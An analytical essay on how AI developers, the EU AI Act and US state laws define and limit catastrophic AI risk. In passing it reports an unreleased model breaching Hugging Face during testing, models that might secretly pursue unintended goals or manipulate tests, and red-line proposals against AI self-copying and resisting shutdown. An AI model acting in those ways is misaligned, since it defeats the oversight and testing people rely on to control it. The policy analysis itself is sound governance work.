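OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the harm it covers much more precisely than the risk it allows. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for meeting that standard, but the standard does not include a probability.

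Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no death toll, though it uses COVID-19 as a benchmark for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published their own frameworks in 2025. The table compares those texts with the OpenAI and Anthropic ones.

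| Developer | How bad the harm must be | How low the risk must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Sufficiently" minimized |
| Anthropic | Existential threats or destabilized global systems | Justified by the benefits |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a figure | Reduced to "manageable" levels |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, described as scenarios | Low enough that the model gives no significant help towards a scenario |
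| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Under 1 in 20 restricted requests answered |

OpenAI and xAI therefore give a number for severity but none for probability. Staff can use a severity figure to decide which dangers to study, but not when to stop development, because OpenAI's definition covers a disaster that would kill 5,000 people whether its yearly chance is one in ten or one in a billion. The definition also puts that disaster in the same class as the death of all eight billion people.

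xAI's second number looks more like a tolerance, but it measures how a model behaves in a test. If testers send 10,000 restricted requests, the model can answer 499 of them and pass. Whether 499 answers would make an attack likely depends on who asks and what the answers contain. xAI also requires its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Staff can follow both rules and outsiders could check them, which is more than one can say for "manageable". They are limits on key risk indicators, though, and xAI hasn't tied them to a maximum chance of 100 deaths.

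OpenAI has begun to replace the text of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, it announced a rewrite, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The question is sensible, but "sufficient", like "sufficiently minimize", leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

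The August announcement did include a rule that staff can follow. Automated monitors must watch reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for all models above a certain capability, and the target is to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This takes about 20% more computing power. The Next Web remarked that, until the new framework appeared, 20% was the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to. That number measures the extra computing power a precaution requires, so it doesn't show how much risk remains.

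### From "acceptable" to "justified"

Anthropic once promised more in its first policy, from 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that policy required safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". The company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment gave the requirement some force, although Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable".

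Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in cases its commitments don't cover.

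Weighing risks against benefits is reasonable, but it doesn't set a ceiling on the risk. A company that expected its models to save 100 million lives could, on expected deaths alone, justify a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. Nothing suggests that Anthropic reasons this crudely, but its policy has no equivalent of HSE's limits, above which a risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.

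Anthropic (2026) wrote in its version history that the Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but the headings in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe the level of risk in words. One concern is that a model might secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The report calls the severe and pervasive form of this "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

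Suppose two directors both take "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, but one takes "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 and the other takes it to mean one in 1,000. The first would put the chance that such a model exists and the safeguards would fail to contain it at 2%. The second would put it at 0.04%, which is 50 times lower. A board needs an agreed scale for such words before it can compare them with any limit.

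One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, is fairly exact. Such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, for growth of about 81-fold.

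Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". In a system card dated a day earlier, the company had said it didn't consider its newest model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

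Meeting the threshold requires an outside review of the Risk Report if the public version leaves out important information, but it doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The policy also lists security and monitoring work that Anthropic will do, and says the company cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level" of AI this advanced.

A model can also cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had private access to Anthropic's data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Both can be true if the threshold is meant to mark when people should look harder. But an outsider who knows that a model has crossed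 a threshold still doesn't know how dangerous it is.

### SaferAI's marks

SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each company on 65 weighted criteria covering how it identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Each percentage score comes with supporting quotations, the assessors' reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

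Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The assessors also scored a hypothetical company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion. It got 54%, so the industry could triple its median by adopting practices that already exist.

Copying one another would help the companies much less with risk tolerance. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance, so even the imaginary company would have scored badly. The companies' thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that had stated a maximum probability for a given severity would presumably have scored well, because the assessors were looking for that.

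The scores have important limits. SaferAI scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. It gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, and it acknowledges that scoring is partly subjective. Its criteria come from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the assessors, so a company that disagreed with that framework could score badly for a defensible choice. The assessors say that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

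None of this casts much doubt on the finding about tolerances, because anyone can check the frameworks for a probability. The overall scores are easier to dispute. For instance, whether Anthropic deserves its 34% depends on how much weight a reader gives to having a named officer for the policy, on which Anthropic scored 75% and the median company scored zero.

### Competitors and the marginal-risk clause

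Anthropic says it gave up the promise of acceptable risk mainly because other developers might continue if one paused. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

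The earlier policy was less absolute than this account suggests. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and find that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta applied its highest risk level to a model that would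 "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched what others already offered would not reach that level.

All these clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. A good argument for considering it is that a company protects almost nobody by refusing to explain how to make a particular toxin if anyone can already download a model that explains it.

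A limit on marginal risk alone doesn't cap total risk, because small additions accumulate. Suppose existing AI models create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each of ten companies plans a release that would add 0.1 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that its release would add only a tenth to the existing risk. After all ten releases, the chance is 2%, and that becomes the baseline for the next ones. Such a limit resembles the "asteroid test" from the collider debate, under which a new danger was acceptable because another already existed.

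OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay "more protective" than a competitor's is also weaker than it sounds, because such clauses let a company lower its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful competitor. Suppose the competitor's filters stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. If OpenAI cut its figure to 60%, it would still meet the condition, but 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through. It could argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, because attackers could already use the competitor's model.

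Anthropic attaches more conditions. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it must publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must approve the Risk Report. These conditions make a careless decision harder, but Anthropic itself determines whether the industry's risk is high. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

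Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. This suggests a commercial motive alongside the stated one, but the two are hard to separate because a company that falls behind loses both revenue and influence over safety. Competition hasn't prevented all restraint. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

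Competition is a serious reason for a company not to promise to stop, but a much weaker reason not to state a number, because the company can publish a tolerance without promising to stay within it whatever its rivals do. Dutch authorities could approve a site above the guide value for societal risk as long as they justified the decision. An AI developer could likewise write, "We consider one in 100,000 a year the most that our models should add to the risk of human extinction. We believe we are above it, and here is why we are continuing." Anthropic has gone part of the way by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it also gave a number, readers could see how significant those risks are.

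### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Developers also say that the science isn't ready. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed. It therefore asks for a "strong argument" that a system is safe. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid any precise test, including a numeric one.

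Expert teams assessing the ammonia store differed by a factor of 14,000 on how often a loading arm would fail, and estimates of extinction risk are surely even less reliable. No developer could honestly claim to tell a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from a one-in-10,000 risk.

The difficulty also affects capability thresholds, which developers prefer. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In 2024 it had admitted that some of its evaluations weren't designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for, because it couldn't predict capabilities confidently enough. Capability thresholds are still easier to test than the probability of extinction, because testers can run the model, but this advantage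 shrinks as models approach the thresholds that matter most.

A company can also set a limit before it knows how to measure the risk. Koessler and colleagues propose that an AI company use a risk threshold to help choose its capability thresholds, much as American nuclear regulators use their stated number to set the rules for plants.

If estimates are poor, a cautious board would compare its limit with the upper end of the plausible range, which would make a numeric limit very demanding. If informed people can't rule out a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company with a limit of one in 10,000 would have to wait until they could. Developers may therefore fear that a number would restrict them too much as much as they fear that it would be meaningless. This is only an inference from what such a limit would require, and no company has said so.

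The participants in the 2025 AI Action Summit who doubted that frontier AI could follow the nuclear and aviation example were right about an important part of the method. Engineers can test a thousand valves and combine the results because a valve works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model behaves differently outside a test, its failure rate in the test is a poor guide to its failure rate in use. Unlike two well-separated generators, AI safeguards may also share a weakness, for instance if one model monitors another of the same kind.

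Those differences make it harder to show that an AI system meets a limit, but they don't make a higher risk more tolerable. If anything, an industry that can't produce evidence like aviation's has less reason to be confident that its risk is as low. AI developers could also adopt part of aviation's approach without using probabilities, by requiring that no single safeguard failure lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI already aims for something like this. It describes layers of protection that should prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert if one layer fails.

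### Who should choose the number?

A developer can also argue that it has no right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate, preferably under similar standards in different countries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mathur, the proposal would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks were unacceptable.

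This is a strong argument about who should have the final say. HSE didn't want to leave such decisions to experts alone, and a company that sells AI is an even worse judge than an expert with no stake in the result.

Until a regulator acts, a developer could publish the level of risk it already accepts as a provisional limit, and invite the regulator to replace it with a stricter one. This would also help regulators by showing them what the best-informed companies consider achievable. If a law lets a regulator block "unacceptable" risk, someone still has to define "unacceptable". Otherwise each blocked company could argue in court that its risk was acceptable, as Dutch companies could have done if the law hadn't prescribed a calculation.

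### What outsiders suspect: the jury

Developers or their leaders have given the reasons discussed so far in some form. Outsiders infer another reason, fear of lawsuits, from what happened to other companies that put risks to life in writing. The frameworks don't mention it as a reason to avoid a number.

In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated the cost of deaths from fuel-fed fires in the company's cars. He multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each and divided the result by 41 million cars, getting about $2.40 per car. In 1999 lawyers for six people who had been badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used the memo against the company. A Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to about $1.1 billion.

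W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to life, examined this reaction in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a written account of a case against a carmaker. A faulty electrical system had caused fires that killed four people a year. A safer design would have cost $400 for each of 40,000 cars, or $16 million a year. The mock jurors decided whether the company should pay punitive damages and, if so, how much.

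Viscusi varied what the company had done beforehand. In one version, it thought the risk was insignificant and made no calculation. In another, it compared the cost of the safer design with the value of the lives the design would save. It valued each life at $800,000, about what courts had awarded the victims' families, which put the benefit at $3.2 million a year. In a third, it used $3 million per life, in line with the figure American road-safety regulators used. That raised the benefit to $12 million, still less than the cost.

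The mock jurors tended to punish the company more heavily if it had done the calculation, so a company that wanted to avoid punitive damages would have done better not to do it. They also tended to award more when the company had used the higher value of life, even though using a higher value leads a company to install more safety devices. Viscusi's explanation was that jurors started from the company's figure and chose a sum large enough to get its attention.

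These people each read a short summary, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and has to agree. The case also concerned a known defect that kept killing people, while an AI developer's tolerance would cover an event that might never happen. But a lawyer could use the tolerance in much the same way. If a company had written that it would accept a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people, and the accident happened, the families' lawyer would tell the jury that the company had decided in advance that those deaths were tolerable.

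This is a plausible reason not to state a tolerance for accidents that leave survivors, but a poor reason not to state one for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A developer could state a tolerance for extinction alone, although its lawyers might worry that a jury would treat the figure as evidence of the developer's attitude to smaller disasters.

Developers already disclose alarming risks when the law rewards it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its share filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people could sue over harm from its models. Such a warning helps protect a company from investors who later complain that they didn't know. Publishing a tolerance would offer no such protection, and it would show that the company knew of the danger and chose to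 accept some of it. If lawmakers wanted companies to publish tolerances, they could limit the use of those tolerances as evidence for punitive damages, or have a regulator set the figure.

SaferAI suggests a simpler motive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pauses, and often left unclear who could veto a decision. This flexibility helps a company that wants to avoid being caught breaking a promise, though the assessors allow that it may also be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain.

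### Why not simply say zero?

A ban would avoid most of these problems. It needs no estimate, and a jury would probably like it. Bank boards write such bans even though they know their systems will fail.

Amodei says that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". A literal ban on catastrophic risk would therefore forbid release. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But he doesn't say how small, or what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

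He also objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build it. He is right about that, but it isn't an argument against a numeric limit. The chance that an aircraft crashes also depends on how people build it, and the FAA sets a number to influence their choices.

His objection to zero applies only if it is read literally as zero risk. A developer could instead say that it would never knowingly release a model with a particular dangerous behaviour, or that it would respond to every warning sign. Staff could follow those rules without proving that the remaining risk was zero.

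Developers may also avoid the phrase "zero tolerance" because nobody would believe them, though this is again an inference. Amodei put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 25% in September 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. A year later, one Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). These are personal guesses about AI as a whole, so they don't strictly contradict a promise about one company's models. But Anthropic has told investors that its own technology could pose existential risks, and a promise of zero tolerance would seem inconsistent with that warning.

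The guesses would also make a numeric tolerance awkward. If the 10% refers to the next 20 years and the risk is the same each year, it comes to about 0.5% a year for the industry, or roughly one in 1,000 for each of five equally dangerous developers. A company that published a limit of one in a million would have to explain why some of its own staff thought the risk was 1,000 times higher. If it published one in 1,000, it would be telling the public it accepted a risk of human extinction equal to the highest risk of death HSE tolerates for a single worker.

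## European and American law: what developers must put in writing

The European Union and three American states now have rules on how the largest AI developers must describe and limit catastrophic risk. None of these rules sets a maximum probability of disaster, so each developer still chooses its own limit. The rules differ in how precise that limit must be and what happens to a developer that exceeds it.

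### Tiers, margins and a rule for stopping

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to the public. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act gives little detail on how to fulfil them, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may also comply in other ways.

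*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define tiers for each systemic risk, based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance in case its testers failed to draw out everything the model can do.

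A developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks specified in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer tests how well its model helps untrained people plan the production of a dangerous virus. It decides that a model scoring 50% needs stronger safeguards. Its earlier tests understated what models could do by up to eight points, so it acts at 42%. If a new model scores 45%, the developer must treat the risk as unacceptable until it has strengthened the safeguards and assessed the risk again.

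Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

Staff can follow a limit of 42%, but nobody has to state how many attacks a year they expect from a model at that level. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the developer can express it as a word such as "moderate". Measure 1.1 also calls for an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A developer could therefore comply by giving a probability for when a dangerous capability will arrive while describing the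 risk of harm only as "moderate".

Before release, the developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The developer in the example would have to explain why it chose 50% and why eight points was a large enough margin.

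The drafters gave developers more discretion over time. LexisNexis (2025) reports that in the third draft, in March 2025, they dropped key performance indicators and asked developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Who signed and who checks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. It still has to comply with the Act.

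Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There seems to be no public decision yet on whether any developer's criteria are good enough, so it is unclear how strictly the Commission will interpret "measurable" or "appropriate".

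The Commission could check a test score by running the model itself. The justification would be much harder to check, because the EU has not required everyone to use the same method, whereas the Dutch did for hazardous sites. Two developers could test the same model and place it in different tiers.

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if necessary.

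### What the AI Act simply forbids

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited certain practices. For example, companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, which is more than the maximum for mismanaging a risk of mass death.

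These bans are zero-tolerance rules that an authority can enforce. To find out whether an employer uses software that infers emotions, an inspector doesn't have to estimate how much harm the software does. The bans are harder to apply where they mention consequences. The ban on manipulative techniques, for example, covers only those that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so someone has to judge a probability.

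The activities that might lead to extinction, such as training and releasing a powerful model, also produce useful software. A developer could not tell from a law against causing extinction which models to withhold. A legislature that wanted an enforceable ban would have to prohibit some earlier act that an inspector could observe.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The three American states rely mainly on publication. The table shows how their laws differ on outside checks and penalties.

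| State | In force | Compulsory outside audit | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 came first. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.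 An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this one gives figures for severity but none for probability. A court would have to decide how likely the harm must be before the risk counts as "material".

SB 53 treats marginal risk more strictly than some developers' own frameworks do. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the law covers. A developer can exclude instructions for making a toxin if a textbook already contains similar ones, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

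California's AI safety law places its main duty on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers five to eight companies. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards. The law doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable, and it doesn't limit how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

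If a company doesn't follow its own framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than 18 hours. A late amendment to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The company can also change the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expected to exceed its limit could raise the limit first.

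### The ban New York removed

New York's legislature tried to limit the risk itself. In June 2025 it passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

This had no number either, but it would have given courts a standard that the developer had not written. They could have decided case by case which risks were unreasonable, much as British courts decide which precautions are reasonably practicable. But a developer might not have known whether a model was legal until a court ruled on it, possibly after people had died.

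Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to the figures in the table, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

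The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk but requires slightly more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds and safeguards. That phrase could help the attorney general challenge a framework that makes no specific commitments. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also require more reports or publications. It could perhaps use that power to ask developers how much risk they accept, but the Act doesn't oblige it to.

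### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled in significant part on the other two. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit will become compulsory in 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with its obligations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

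What an auditor can find out depends on what the developer wrote. If the framework requires monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes, she can check the logs to see whether they did. If it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, she can confirm that a committee met and concluded that they did, but she would have trouble showing that the committee was wrong.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its reported terms don't include a maximum level of risk, so the auditor would presumably have to use each company's own standard.

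### When a company is fined for breaking its own words

A developer in California can be worse off for stating a precise limit on risk. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models there, and each company's filters let through one dangerous request in 500. The first company's framework allows no more than one in 2,000, so the attorney general can prove a violation with the company's own test results. The second company's framework promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so he would have to persuade a court that one in 500 was not sufficient, while the company's experts testified that it was.

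A ban can expose a company in the same way. If a framework says, "We will never release a model that has evaded our monitoring," releasing one such model can break the promise. "We have zero tolerance for catastrophe" is much safer for the company, because a prosecutor would probably need a catastrophe to prove a breach.

A maximum probability of catastrophe creates a different problem, because a breach would be hard to prove. If a company set its limit at one in 10,000 a year, the attorney general would struggle to show that the true figure was higher. The best evidence would be an estimate by the company's own staff, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to make one. The mock jurors who punished a carmaker more heavily for calculating the cost of safety created a similar incentive to avoid such estimates.

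Good faith is only a partial defence under SB 53. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exception doesn't mention failures to comply with the framework, so a company that sincerely but wrongly believed it was within its limit could still face a penalty, although the amount depends on how serious the violation was.

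The fines alone are probably too small to influence companies much. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises could cost it far more in lost customers and private lawsuits. Most frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, so the laws can't have caused the vagueness. Anthropic dropped its promise of an "acceptable level" of risk the month after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as its main reason. The American laws still give companies another reason to stay vague.

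### Does a demand for measurable criteria help?

A tier defined only as "severe capability" would be too vague to meet the EU's Measure 4.1. But a signatory that wants to avoid a breach can still choose a precise tier that is very lenient. If it expects its next model to score 45%, a tier at 50% with an eight-point margin would require it to act, while a tier at 80% would let it continue as before.

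The developer would have to justify the 80%, so the outcome depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a poor justification. The Commission has more leverage than an American attorney general because, under the AI Act, it could fine a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A fine that large gives a company good reason to take the regulator's objections seriously, but also to set a tier it is sure it can meet.

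Experts had asked for outside checks before any of the three states passed its law. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 166 took part. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published their paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, in 2025.

| Statement | Average rating |
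| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The state laws make thresholds enforceable but let companies set them, the arrangement the experts liked least. Under the EU's Code, the developer still makes the first proposal, but the AI Office can question it, which is closer to what the experts wanted.

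The experts were much less sure about using numbers. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative or at least expressed as numerical ranges, a larger neutral share than for any other statement. This may be partly because the statement covered every kind of threshold, from computing power to the probability of harm.

The survey also has a bias towards thresholds. It never directly asked whether they were a good idea, which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge may have implied that they were. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, so the results may not represent the whole field.

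Respondents from the private sector were less supportive than others of basing capability thresholds on a limit on risk. They rated the idea −0.08 on average, compared with 0.70 among everyone else. The difference is uncertain because only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in private companies. Still, it suggests that people in industry may be less keen to tie their tests to a stated level of risk.

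## Absolute rules for AI: red lines and the training pauses of 2026

Lawmakers in Europe and America have mostly let AI developers set their own limits on catastrophic risk. Some scientists and campaigners want absolute limits that no developer could loosen. Their proposals come closest to zero tolerance for an AI catastrophe. The events of 2026 give some idea of how such rules would work.

### What campaigners want to ban

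In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, manage the campaign. Its signatories include 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that apply "under any circumstances".

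The campaign doesn't endorse any particular prohibition and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include both uses of AI by people, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, and actions by AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. The organizers have since held six workshops in five countries, where the same six areas of risk came up repeatedly, but they report no new agreement between governments on where the lines should be.

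One example of a red line would ban developing any AI system that people couldn't shut down immediately if they lost control of it. An inspector could order a shutdown drill to check whether staff can stop a model that isn't resisting, but the drill would show much less about whether they could stop a model that resists.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. The accompanying text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than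 50,000 people had signed by late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety. In the organizers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

A ban on training superintelligence prohibits an activity, which is usually the easiest kind of ban to enforce. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. But nobody can reliably tell beforehand whether a particular run will produce superintelligence, so an enforceable ban would have to use a substitute, such as a limit on computing power. That limit would also forbid some models that are nowhere near superintelligent.

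Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would ban particular AI behaviours. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), he and eight colleagues listed nine behaviours that could be banned, including an AI copying itself, breaking into computer systems, impersonating a human and advising on weapons of mass destruction. They wanted each banned behaviour to be well defined, obviously unacceptable and forbidden everywhere, but admitted that some of their examples fall short. For instance, whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows.

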